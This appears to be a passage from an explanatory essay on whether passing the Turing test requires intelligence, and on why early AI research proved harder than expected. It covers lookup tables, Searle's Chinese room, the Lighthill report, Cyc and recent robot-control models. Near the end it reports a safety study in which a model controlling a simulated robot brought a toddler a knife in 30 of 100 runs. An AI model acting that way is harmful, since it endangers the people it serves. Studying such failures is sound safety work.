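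The length in bits of the longest conversation such a table could cover is the base-2 logarithm of the table's size. For a size of 10²⁰⁰, this is about 664 bits, which Shieber gives as roughly 670, or about 140 words. The judge would get through them in about forty seconds. Even if Shieber had underestimated the capacity of the universe by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would cover only about four minutes of conversation.

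Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, repeats the calculation with better figures and gets 36.6 seconds. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds. He also accounts for the speed of light, since a reply stored on the far side of the universe would take billions of years to arrive. A memory close enough to answer during the test could hold enough replies for about 27 seconds of questioning. One with a radius of a mile, storing a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could hold enough for 5.6 seconds.

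### From a few answers to a general ability

A judge asks only some of the possible questions, so a machine with a very small table of stored answers could pass by luck if the table happened to cover them. To address this gap in the argument, Shieber borrowed the interactive proof from theoretical computer science, in which one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions.

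In his example, a prover claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, and not the same network drawn in two ways. The verifier can't check this directly, so she secretly picks one of the two, scrambles the positions of its points, and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell, but if they are the same, the scrambled copy gives no clue and the prover has to guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The verifier never gets an ordinary proof, but she can make the chance of error as small as she likes by repeating the test.

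Shieber applies similar reasoning to conversation. Suppose a machine has a general ability if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. The judge picks *k* sequences at random and passes the machine if it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them. Shieber shows that a machine without the general ability passes with a probability below e^(−k/16), where e is about 2.718. The bound follows from a standard result on how far a random sample is likely to differ from the whole.

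The formula puts the chance of a false positive at no more than 1 in 518 for 100 samples, 1 in 140 million for 300, and 1 in 1.4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000. Shieber gives the figure for 300 as about 1 in 10¹⁰, and adds that at that rate nobody would expect a false positive even after testing as many machines as there are people. But his formula reaches 1 in 10¹⁰ only at 369 samples, and at 300 it would allow nearly sixty false positives among eight billion machines. The mistake is harmless because the formula gives only an upper limit, which is well above the real chance. If a machine responds sensibly to exactly half of all sequences, its chance of getting at least 75 out of 100 right is about 1 in 3.5 million, and at least 225 out of 300 about 1 in 10¹⁸.

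A machine that does well on enough random samples almost certainly could have answered most of the questions that nobody asked. If each sample lasts a minute or more, there are too many such questions for any table to hold the answers. A table with 10²⁰⁰ entries would cover only one in 10¹⁰¹ of the possible one-minute sequences. So the machine must be working out its replies by some method that needs less storage than a table.

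The formula's weak point is its assumption that the judge draws each sequence randomly and independently from all the possible ones, which no judge does. Shieber notes that a judge who builds new questions on earlier answers can in theory find faults faster than random sampling would. But judges can also do much worse. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, for example, made small talk far more often than they asked about knowledge or reasoning. A thousand chats about how somebody's day went sample only one small part of the language, so they are good evidence only of a machine's ability to chat about its day.

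Readers of a transcript are in a weaker position than the judge because they don't know how the judge chose the questions. Shieber gives the example of a demonstration in which the questioner sticks to subjects the program handles well. Such a demonstration can look very impressive to an audience that doesn't know this.

There is also a way to cheat that gets no harder as the questioning gets longer. Shieber wrote a six-line program that takes part in two tests at once and sends each judge's remarks to the other. Both judges get fluent replies because they are talking to each other. His argument therefore works only if the judge can rule out a person at the other end.

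### Adding by lookup and adding by method

It is hard to say how a machine that cannot look up its answers would produce them in conversation. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, chose a simpler task, addition, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (Levesque, 2009). A person who doesn't know how to add sits in a room with a book. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and expect the sums.

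Levesque's Book A contains the sum of every possible list of twenty ten-digit numbers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. To find a sum, a person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on down the list, then copies out the number at the end. Nobody would call this adding, but the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries to handle an input that fits on one page. A partial version is no use, because a book with 10²⁰ of the entries has only a one in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

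Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It replaces the 10²⁰⁰ entries with a table of the hundred possible sums of two digits and instructions for using it. The person starts with the right-hand column and keeps a running total, adding each of the twenty digits with three lookups in the table. At the bottom of the column he writes down the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Ten columns of twenty digits take 600 lookups.

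According to Levesque, someone who memorises Book B has learned to add, even if he has never heard of addition and doesn't know what the symbols stand for. Most children learn much the same procedure. Book B is also easy to extend to longer lists, perhaps with one more page, whereas each extra number on the list makes Book A ten billion times bigger.

Levesque then imagines an intermediate device that stores the sum of every *pair* of ten-digit numbers. It would need 10²⁰ entries, which was at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. With this device, a person could fake the addition of two such numbers. To add twenty, he would have to enter them one after another and keep track of what to carry. This is addition in bigger steps, with each ten-digit number treated as a single digit in base ten billion. More memory allows bigger steps, but the person still has to know how to combine them.

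Levesque argues that the same goes for any other procedure. Once the input is too big to look up, the person has to split the numbers up, work on the pieces and combine the results, and we would call any method of doing that "addition", however odd it was. He doesn't prove this, but it is plausible. A fast multiplication method published in 1962 looks nothing like the one taught at school, and everybody agrees that it is multiplication.

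For a task like adding long lists of numbers, the easiest way to imitate the ability is to build it. A programmer who wanted only to fool people into thinking a machine could add would still end up writing a program that adds.

Levesque thinks this applies even more strongly to unrestricted conversation, because it is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers. His argument is less secure here, because most remarks have many acceptable replies, including "no idea", whereas a sum has one right answer and anyone can check every digit. A person who received twenty ten-digit numbers in a Turing test would probably refuse to add them, so a machine could refuse too. How hard a task is to fake depends on how complicated it is and on how many mistakes and evasions the judge will accept. If the judge accepts very few, the programmer has to give the machine a method for doing the task.

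In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) turns the contrast between the two books into a definition. A system *memorises* if its description has to grow as it covers more cases, and it *knows* if a description of fixed length covers more and more of them. Choi argues that a finite rulebook for conversation must contain methods for arithmetic, since a questioner can ask about numbers of any size. Choi extends this argument to geography and history, where it is only partly right. Nobody can calculate the date of a battle, so people memorise it, as a machine would. But nobody can memorise every question that uses the date. Someone may ask whether a certain general was old enough to have fought there, or whether news of the battle could have reached another city before a treaty was signed. Answering these questions takes both stored facts and a way of combining them.

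### Short questions on any subject

Even short questioning can be difficult if it can be about anything. In *Can Machines Think?* (first published in 1985), Dennett wrote that people misjudge the size of the task "by orders of magnitude". His defence of the Turing test rests on what he called the quick-probe assumption, that nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things.

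He explained it with a test for great cities. A visitor with little time might ask whether, on a randomly chosen day, one can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that has all of these will almost certainly have a great deal else, though these things do not themselves make it great. The test fails if people in the city know about it beforehand, because even a small town could then pass by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt.

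One of Dennett's examples comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. A committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Readers know at once that "they" means the group. If "advocated" is changed to "feared", "they" means the committee. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers must be using what they know about committees and parades. Such a question takes a few seconds to ask, and a questioner can come up with a practically unlimited number of new ones.

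Dennett also tried this kind of questioning on CYRUS, a program that answered questions as if it were Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. It could answer many questions about Vance's travels and meetings, but when Dennett asked whether it had ever met a female head of state, it could not answer yes or no. A program that handles only the kinds of questions its designers foresaw can do well in a demonstration and still fail on the next question.

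In 1985 Dennett thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass the Turing test. That forecast looks bad now that language models have passed with ordinary judges. His quick-probe assumption has held up much better. The programs that pass as human in unrestricted conversation can also do many other things, such as writing software, while ELIZA did much worse and could do almost nothing else. But most of the judges did not probe at all, so their verdicts are weak evidence for or against the assumption. Famous probes also lose their value, because a machine may have memorised the answers.

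### Tricks that shrink the table

Shieber's argument rules out a machine that stores whole conversations, which ELIZA does not do. ELIZA avoids the explosion in stored replies by ignoring most of what the user types, so a single rule covers an unlimited number of sentences. If every remark a judge made were one of a thousand familiar kinds, a program that answered only the latest remark would need a thousand replies, while one that took account of everything the judge had said would need 10³⁰ by the tenth turn. The first program is far smaller, but it contradicts itself and keeps no track of what the judge said earlier, and longer conversations give the judge more chances to notice.

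Block himself suggested combining a modest tree with tricks like ELIZA's. People misread questions, get bored, ramble and complain about the test, so a machine that did the same would need fewer good answers. The judge and the machine might also keep to Basic English, a simplified form of English with 850 words. Block admitted such tricks only postpone the explosion, but thought they might postpone it long enough.

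McDermott replies that "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Suppose the judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. An exhaustive tree needs a separate branch for every name he might have given. A programmer would write one branch and store the name in a slot, which saves a huge amount of space. But the program then remembers what it was told and uses it later, which is part of understanding a conversation. To shrink the tree much further, the programmer would have to deal with grammar, meaning and changes of topic, which are research problems in AI. McDermott wrote in 2013 that nobody had proposed a list of simple tricks that would work, and that the burden of proof lay with anyone who said it could be done.

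This is a good answer to people who suppose that a chatbot program ten times longer would survive ten times as much questioning, but it doesn't prove that every program between ELIZA and a human mind must be intelligent. A program could be more sophisticated than a lookup table and still have large gaps that most judges would never find.

A similar calculation applies to language models. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's experiment, has 405 billion adjustable values, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size could cover every possible input of about 43 bits, or roughly nine words, so the model cannot be answering from a store of complete conversations. It could still be recombining shorter memorised pieces, and the calculation doesn't measure how much of its performance comes from that.

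### Whether the giant table would be unintelligent

Nearly everyone who hears of Block's machine agrees that it has no intelligence, but McDermott thinks they agree too quickly. He asks where the table could have come from. If a vast team of people wrote it by acting out every conversation, the judge is really talking to those people after a delay, and the machine should be disqualified. He proposes an origin that needs no such team.

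Suppose that a computer program models Aunt Bertha's mind accurately, apart perhaps from conscious experience. It repeatedly reads a remark, computes a reply and sends it. Compilers, the programs that turn code into a form a computer can run, often speed up loops by writing out the repeated steps one after another. Because the test lasts only an hour, a compiler could write out the whole loop. It could then write a separate set of steps for every remark the judge might make, and simplify each set until only the reply was left. None of these changes would affect what the program does in the test, and the result would be Block's table. McDermott finds no plausible point in this process at which the program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the original program was intelligent, nobody can simply assume that the table is not.

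He adds that we can't tell from the tree of possible conversations how a machine gets from one point in it to the next. Specifying one position among 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ takes only about 61,000 bits, less than eight kilobytes. Any program that runs for an hour moves through a tree like this, whether it reasons or looks up each step.

The difficulty is that the compiler can replace a calculation with its result only by doing the calculation. To build the table, it would in effect have to run the model of Aunt Bertha through every conversation she could have in the hour. The thinking would then have happened before the test, and the table would be replaying it. McDermott himself disqualifies a table written by actors for nearly the same reason.

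If intelligence is the capacity to solve new problems, the lookup table is hard to classify. The problems are new to the judge, but something had already worked through all of them before the test began. Very little depends on whether we call the table intelligent, because nobody will ever meet such a machine. Anyone who wants to dismiss a real program as a mere lookup table has to show that its answers were stored in advance.

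In 1980 the philosopher John Searle took the more radical position that even an efficient program would not understand what it was saying. In his thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in messages, and by following the book he produces replies that they can't distinguish from a native speaker's. Searle says that the man understands none of the messages, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. If he is right, no behaviour is enough for understanding, however long the questioning goes on.

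The usual response is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and throw it away. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Levesque objects that this depends on what is in the book. If it were like Book A, the man would learn nothing by memorising it, but such a book could not exist. If it were like Book B, he would learn to understand Chinese, though he might not realise it, as a person can learn to add without knowing that it is called addition.

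A defender of Searle can reply that adding is just following a procedure, while understanding Chinese includes knowing what the words refer to, and that no amount of manipulating symbols will provide that knowledge. Shieber considers the claim "too woolly to argue against". Either way, the claim is not about solving problems, since Searle assumes from the start that the room gives good answers to whatever people ask. He also doesn't say that the book would be short or easy to write.

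## Why AI research proved harder than its founders expected

Searle assumed that somebody could write the book. AI researchers spent about forty years trying to write parts of it by hand, for translation, chess, medical diagnosis and much else. Most of them wanted programs that could do the work, not ones that fooled people, but programs repeatedly did well in demonstrations and then broke down when their makers gave them more to do. The reasons differed from case to case, and some no longer apply.

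### The founders' forecasts

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months studying artificial intelligence. They conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They thought the group could make a significant advance in one summer on a problem such as using language or forming concepts. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory for many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of those machines.

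Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who both took part in the Dartmouth workshop, made more specific predictions in a 1957 talk. They said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their reasons. They had helped to write a program that found proofs of theorems in logic, and they knew of others that designed small electric motors, composed music and played a fair game of checkers. Simon warned his audience that such programs were still very few. The predictions were about what machines would be able to do, and Simon (1998) wrote in an email to Rapaport that they "had nothing to do with the Turing Test".

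Bolder predictions followed in the 1960s. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", and Minsky's 1967 claim that the problems of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1980, when Simon's twenty years were up, no machine could tidy a room or hold a sensible conversation. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the predicted deadline for a computer to become champion.

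### Machine translation

Translation was the first large project to fail. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a group of scientists that advised the US agencies paying for the research, reproduced some of the results, such as "TNT is produced from coal", in *Language and Machines* (1966). The translations were good, but because the programmers chose the sentences and used so few words, they could give each word only the meanings that the demonstration needed.

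Ten years later, ALPAC ran a Russian article on space biology through four systems. One often printed every possible meaning of a word and left the choice to the reader, so a list of plants included "onion/bow" and "countries of the world" became countries of the "world/peace". Another chose one meaning and printed "cages of different fabrics" instead of "cells of different tissues", because Russian has one word for cell and cage and another for tissue and fabric. A third translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". ALPAC observed that the samples from 1954 were more readable than these, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

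The committee also reported a study in which people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output by hand helped, but when the Georgetown project tried this in 1962, after eight years of work, the corrected translations took slightly longer to produce than ordinary translations and cost more.

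A bigger dictionary does not solve the problem, because it gives the program more meanings to rule out. If each word in a twenty-word sentence has two possible translations, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that a program could not always use grammar to choose the right meaning. His example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a child looking for his toy box. Readers know that the pen must be a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, but no dictionary of the time contained that kind of fact. ALPAC quotes Victor Yngve, who ran a translation project at MIT, as writing that the work had met a "semantic barrier" and that translation would be adequate only when a machine could understand the text.

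ALPAC found no prospect of useful machine translation soon and recommended supporting basic research on language instead. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, added that experiments with miniature models of language had "proved seriously deceptive in the past", a warning that also applied to much of the research that followed.

### Search and the Lighthill report

Many early programs treated a problem as a tree of possible steps and searched for a branch that led to a solution. Such a tree can quickly become too large to search. A typical chess position offers about thirty legal moves, so looking ahead one move for each side means examining 30 × 30 = 900 positions, and looking ahead *d* half-moves means examining 30 to the power *d*. The table gives the time this takes at 1,000 positions a second, a good speed for the early 1970s, and at Deep Blue's 200 million.

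| Half-moves ahead | Positions | At 1,000 a second | At 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.9 seconds | under a millisecond |
| 4 | 810,000 | 13.5 minutes | 4 milliseconds |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10⁸ | 8.4 days | 3.6 seconds |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10¹¹ | 21 years | 55 minutes |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 18,700 years | 34 days |
| 12 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 17 million years | 84 years |

In chess, a computer a thousand times faster can search only about one move further for each side. Searching to the end of the game is hopeless, since Shannon put the number of possible games at about 10¹²⁰, according to the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. The same article says that the chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw needed more than an hour for each move.

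A program can skip much of the tree, because once it has found one strong reply to a bad move, it doesn't need to examine the others. At best, this cuts the 6.6 × 10¹¹ positions at eight half-moves to about 1.6 million. To save that much, the program must examine the best moves first, so it already needs some judgement about which moves are good, and in the chess programs of the time people supplied that judgement.

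In the *Lighthill Report*, a review for Britain's Science Research Council, the applied mathematician James Lighthill (1973) blamed the field's disappointments largely on a failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. After twenty-five years of work, he wrote, the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at a county club, and masters beat them easily. Whatever success the programs had, he argued, came from the formula that scored each position, which people had built from human knowledge of chess, while the computer contributed speed and reliability. He saw the same pattern in DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds. He thought it did well because its makers had studied chemistry in great detail, whereas general problem-solving programs always disappointed.

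"Failure to recognise" was a little unfair. The Dartmouth proposal had already called trying every possible answer inefficient and asked for a theory of how big a calculation must be. The researchers knew about the combinatorial explosion but expected to find general methods to control it. The methods they found worked only with a great deal of knowledge about one subject. N. S. Sutherland, a psychologist whose reply appeared with the report, objected that Lighthill had misjudged basic research into the mechanisms of intelligent behaviour, which had its own scientific aims.

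The report badly damaged confidence in AI among British academics and their funding body for almost a decade. The delay therefore reflects both the difficulty of the problem and how few people had the money to work on it.

### SHRDLU and the world of toy blocks

Lighthill added a postscript about SHRDLU, a program that had revived researchers' hopes. Terry Winograd had written it at MIT for his doctoral thesis. It controlled a simulated arm over a simulated table holding coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and it took orders and answered questions in ordinary English. If someone told it to pick up a block with something on top, it cleared the top first. If someone later asked why it had done this, it could trace the action back to the order.

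SHRDLU was a much more serious program than ELIZA. It analysed the grammar of each sentence, turned the meaning into a small program, and ran that program on its record of the table. This let it resolve ambiguities that the translation systems could not. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go in the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top. SHRDLU could check its record for a blue pyramid on a block.

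The method worked because SHRDLU's world contained only the objects on the table, and the record listed the colour, size and position of each. Winograd (1973) gives an example from outside such a world, in which Sam and Bill hope to treat some girls to a film, "but they didn't have any money". As with the parade permit, grammar does not settle who "they" are. Readers pick Sam and Bill because whoever does the inviting usually pays. To handle that sentence as it handled the pyramid, SHRDLU would have needed a record of social customs, and other sentences might have required records of cooking or the law.

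Lighthill expected the combinatorial explosion to oppose any such extension "violently". A large computer had been only just powerful enough for a slow conversation about the table. The program resolved ambiguities by proving theorems about the blocks, and this gets much slower as the number of facts grows. He was right that the method would not extend, but even with unlimited computing speed, somebody would have had to supply the facts.

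SHRDLU can make it hard to tell ability from its imitation. It really could solve problems about blocks that Winograd had never typed in. Observers wrongly took its fluent English as a sign that it could do the same for other subjects, because a person who talks that well about blocks can talk about nearly anything.

### The frame problem

Suppose a robot has recorded that a box is in the kitchen and a lamp is on the table, and it has a rule that carrying the box to the hall puts the box in the hall. After the robot carries the box there, it is obvious to a person that the lamp is still on the table, but this does not follow from the rule, which mentions only the box. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem.

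The obvious remedy is to add statements specifying which facts each action leaves unchanged. With *n* actions and *m* facts, this can take up to *n* × *m* statements. Because most actions change few facts, even a simple robot with a hundred actions and a thousand facts could need close to 100,000 of them.

Programmers did better by listing only what each action changed and assuming that everything else stayed the same. STRIPS, the planning program for Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, did this in the early 1970s, and it worked well in a few tidy rooms containing large blocks. Putting the same assumption into logic proved difficult. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott considered a story in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. They showed that assuming as few changes as possible also allows a version in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and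 the man lives, because both versions contain equally few unexplained changes. Logicians later found ways to exclude the second version, provided someone has listed everything that can affect each fact.

Outside a laboratory, nobody can list everything that an action will and won't change. For example, carrying a box also moves any cat asleep inside it. In a story that Dennett published in 1984, a robot must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions, and the bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot, designed to tell relevant effects from irrelevant ones, stays outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant effects one by one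 so that it can ignore them. People apparently manage, without effort, not to think of such effects at all.

### Expert systems and Cyc

In the 1980s many companies built expert systems, which contain rules that programmers write down after questioning specialists. Each system covered one narrow subject in great detail, as Lighthill had advised. Some worked very well. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s with several hundred rules, recommended treatments for serious infections. In a 1979 trial on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists rated 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty.

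In 1984, McCarthy pointed out that if someone told MYCIN a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration long before then. MYCIN had no rule that a patient must stay alive for the treatment to work, because no doctor would think of mentioning it. Researchers call such systems brittle because they perform well on familiar cases but fail absurdly on others, with no sign that anything is wrong. Mitchell attributes this brittleness to experts' reliance on subconscious knowledge that never got into the rules.

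By the end of the decade, enthusiasm and funding had collapsed for the second time. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

Douglas Lenat thought that if programs lacked common sense, people should write it down for them. He started Cyc in 1984, and his staff used a logical language to record facts that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader knows them, such as that people do not have electrical parts. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions, had taken 2,000 person-years and had cost about $200 million. That is 120 times as many statements as Lenat had planned and nearly six times the labour. Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never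 reached the point where it could learn the rest by reading, as Lenat had hoped.

In one often-told failure, Cyc was given a story about a man called Fred who was shaving in the morning. Cyc had a record that people have no electrical parts, but Fred was holding an electric razor, and the program treated "Fred while shaving" as a thing that included the razor, so it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Another rule would fix this case, but each new rule can also combine with the old ones in ways nobody expected. Cyc's staff were writing a kind of lookup table, much more compact than Block's because its entries could combine, but they never reached the point where new situations stopped requiring new entries.

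### Moravec's paradox

By the 1980s people had noticed that AI often failed at things humans find easy. Minsky put it as "easy things are hard". The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to give computers adult-level performance on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

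Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, because animals that misjudged a jump or missed a predator left fewer offspring. This has given us a lot of highly refined machinery that we are not aware of. Moravec thought that abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because the older machinery supports it. Seeing feels easier to us than arithmetic because we are much better at it, so a programmer who judges a task by how much effort it takes people will wrongly expect vision to be easier to program.

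Simon made this mistake openly. Mitchell quotes him as claiming that everything of interest in cognition happens above 100 milliseconds, "the time it takes you to recognize your mother". Computers at the time were far from being able to recognise someone's mother in a photograph taken in any light and from any angle.

Moravec's argument explains well why the founders misjudged the problem, but it has a mixed record in predicting what machines will do next. Sight is far older than language, yet neural networks could name the objects in photographs about as accurately as people by 2015, some years before any could write a coherent page. The supply of examples seems to explain this order better than evolutionary age does. The web contained millions of labelled photographs and vast amounts of text, but hardly any records of how hands move when tying a shoelace.

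### Robots in late 2026

Researchers have since found a way to offset some of that shortage. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the turning point to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google had taken a model that already handled text and images and trained it to produce robot actions directly, much as it produced words. What the model had learned about objects from the web could then help it with objects that no robot had handled in training.

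Google DeepMind's current system of this type came out on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the system picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This would have looked like science fiction in 1988, but the robot still failed in one of every 25 attempts, at a task whose setting a factory can keep nearly constant.

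General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so a memorised sequence of movements would not have been enough. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts.

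Robots are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of robot tasks, across five sets, that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. But the robots are still slow, and most tasks on real machines remain unsolved.

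AI's remaining failures look a lot like Moravec's paradox. In an October 2026 test, four leading general models beat a specialised robot system at following instructions and judging space, but lost to it at jobs such as opening doors and pouring, according to *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers added a hint to use the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. It could evidently make the movement, but had failed to apply the fact that people pick up pots by the handles, which any model could have stated in words.

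### Hopeful names and four fallacies

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), McDermott argued that his colleagues were misleading themselves by naming parts of a program after the abilities they hoped those parts would have. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did any understanding. He thought the name of Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver had caused needless excitement, and offered "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" as a replacement.

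He called these names "wishful mnemonics". The result resembles the ELIZA effect, in which Weizenbaum's users read too much into a program whose code they had not seen, except that here the programmer makes the mistake.

Mitchell makes the same complaint in describing the third of four fallacies that she blames for the field's repeated overconfidence, and she extends it to the names of tests. When a machine beats the human score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, newspapers report that machines understand language better than people, although the test covers only a small part of language understanding. This criticism does not depend on how good the machines are, and it still applies in full.

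The first fallacy she describes is to suppose that success at a narrow task is a step on a continuous path to general intelligence, a mistake that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus also attacked. She gives three examples of systems that people had hailed as such steps: Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The first two support her argument, since later general systems owe them very little, but GPT-3 counts against it. Lee says many researchers consider GPT-3 the key breakthrough, and today's models were developed from it by enlarging it and training it further. Unlike the other two systems, it could already do many kinds of task without special training for each.

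The second fallacy is the assumption that what is easy for us is easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. In 2021 Mitchell wrote that some things, such as the party game charades, were far beyond any AI, and she counted conversation among the hardest challenges. AI has since met the challenge of conversation, as Jones and Bergen's experiment shows.

The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that human concepts depend on having a body, with its senses, movements and emotions, and doubts that intelligence can be separated from these. That may well be true of people, but it has been a poor guide to machines, since models without bodies now write software and lead the rankings for controlling robots. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected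 GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge after five tries. A defender of Mitchell's view could say that such models rely on the bodily experience of the people who wrote their training text. If so, a machine can acquire much of what people learn through their bodies without having a body itself.

### Which obstacles fell

Translation is the clearest case. Machine translation became useful to the public in the 2000s through programs that counted how often phrases corresponded in millions of existing translations. These programs had nothing that people would call understanding, so to that extent Yngve was wrong. But they still made many of the mistakes that ALPAC had mocked, and the later neural networks that mostly avoid those mistakes take account of what a whole passage is about.

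The combinatorial explosion is a fact of arithmetic and remains, but programs can now learn the judgement that people once supplied. Lighthill correctly saw that search needs knowledge, but he wrongly assumed that the knowledge must come from people. He wrote that learning programs were not considered applicable to computer chess. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions by playing against itself, given only the rules. It then beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

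The shortage of common sense eased in a similar way. Language models usually get Bar-Hillel's "pen" and Winograd's "they" right, in newly written sentences as well as in the famous ones. Staff didn't have to type in the facts about playpens and cinema tickets, because the models learned them in training from ordinary text, most of which mentions such things only indirectly. Cyc's failure therefore shows how much common sense there is and how badly people can list it, but it is little evidence about whether a machine can have it.

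The founders' remark about machine capacity has aged worst. Lee gives the size of GPT-3 as 175 billion adjustable values and its training text as 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each value and token, or 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10²³ in total. The IBM 704, one of the fastest computers on sale in 1955, could do about 12,000 additions a second. It would have needed more than 800 billion years to train GPT-3, about sixty times the age of the universe. GPT-3 is a weak model by present standards. Some other method might have needed little enough computation to run in 1955, but the Dartmouth group could not have used the one that eventually worked, however well they programmed.

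Language models still face a version of the frame problem. They do not keep a list of facts that somebody must update after each action, so they do not need the thousands of statements about lamps and boxes. But they still have to notice which facts matter, and they do this much better when reading a description than when controlling a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first through written descriptions and then by having the models control a simulated robot. In writing, the models nearly always behaved safely. With the robot they often misread their surroundings, and one of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary use would presumably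 be much lower. But a written description makes the task easier, because whoever wrote it has already decided that the toddler and the knife are worth mentioning.

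## Estimates of difficulty from evolution, genetics and mathematics

The history of AI research is a poor measure of how hard intelligence is to produce, because slow computers and lost funding, as well as the difficulty of the problem, held the field back. Some researchers have therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on progress in AI. Biologists know roughly how long evolution took to produce humans and how much information the human genome holds, and mathematicians have proved limits on what programs can learn or predict. These kinds of evidence concern different senses of "hard", so the estimates can range from quite small to enormous.

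### The argument from evolution

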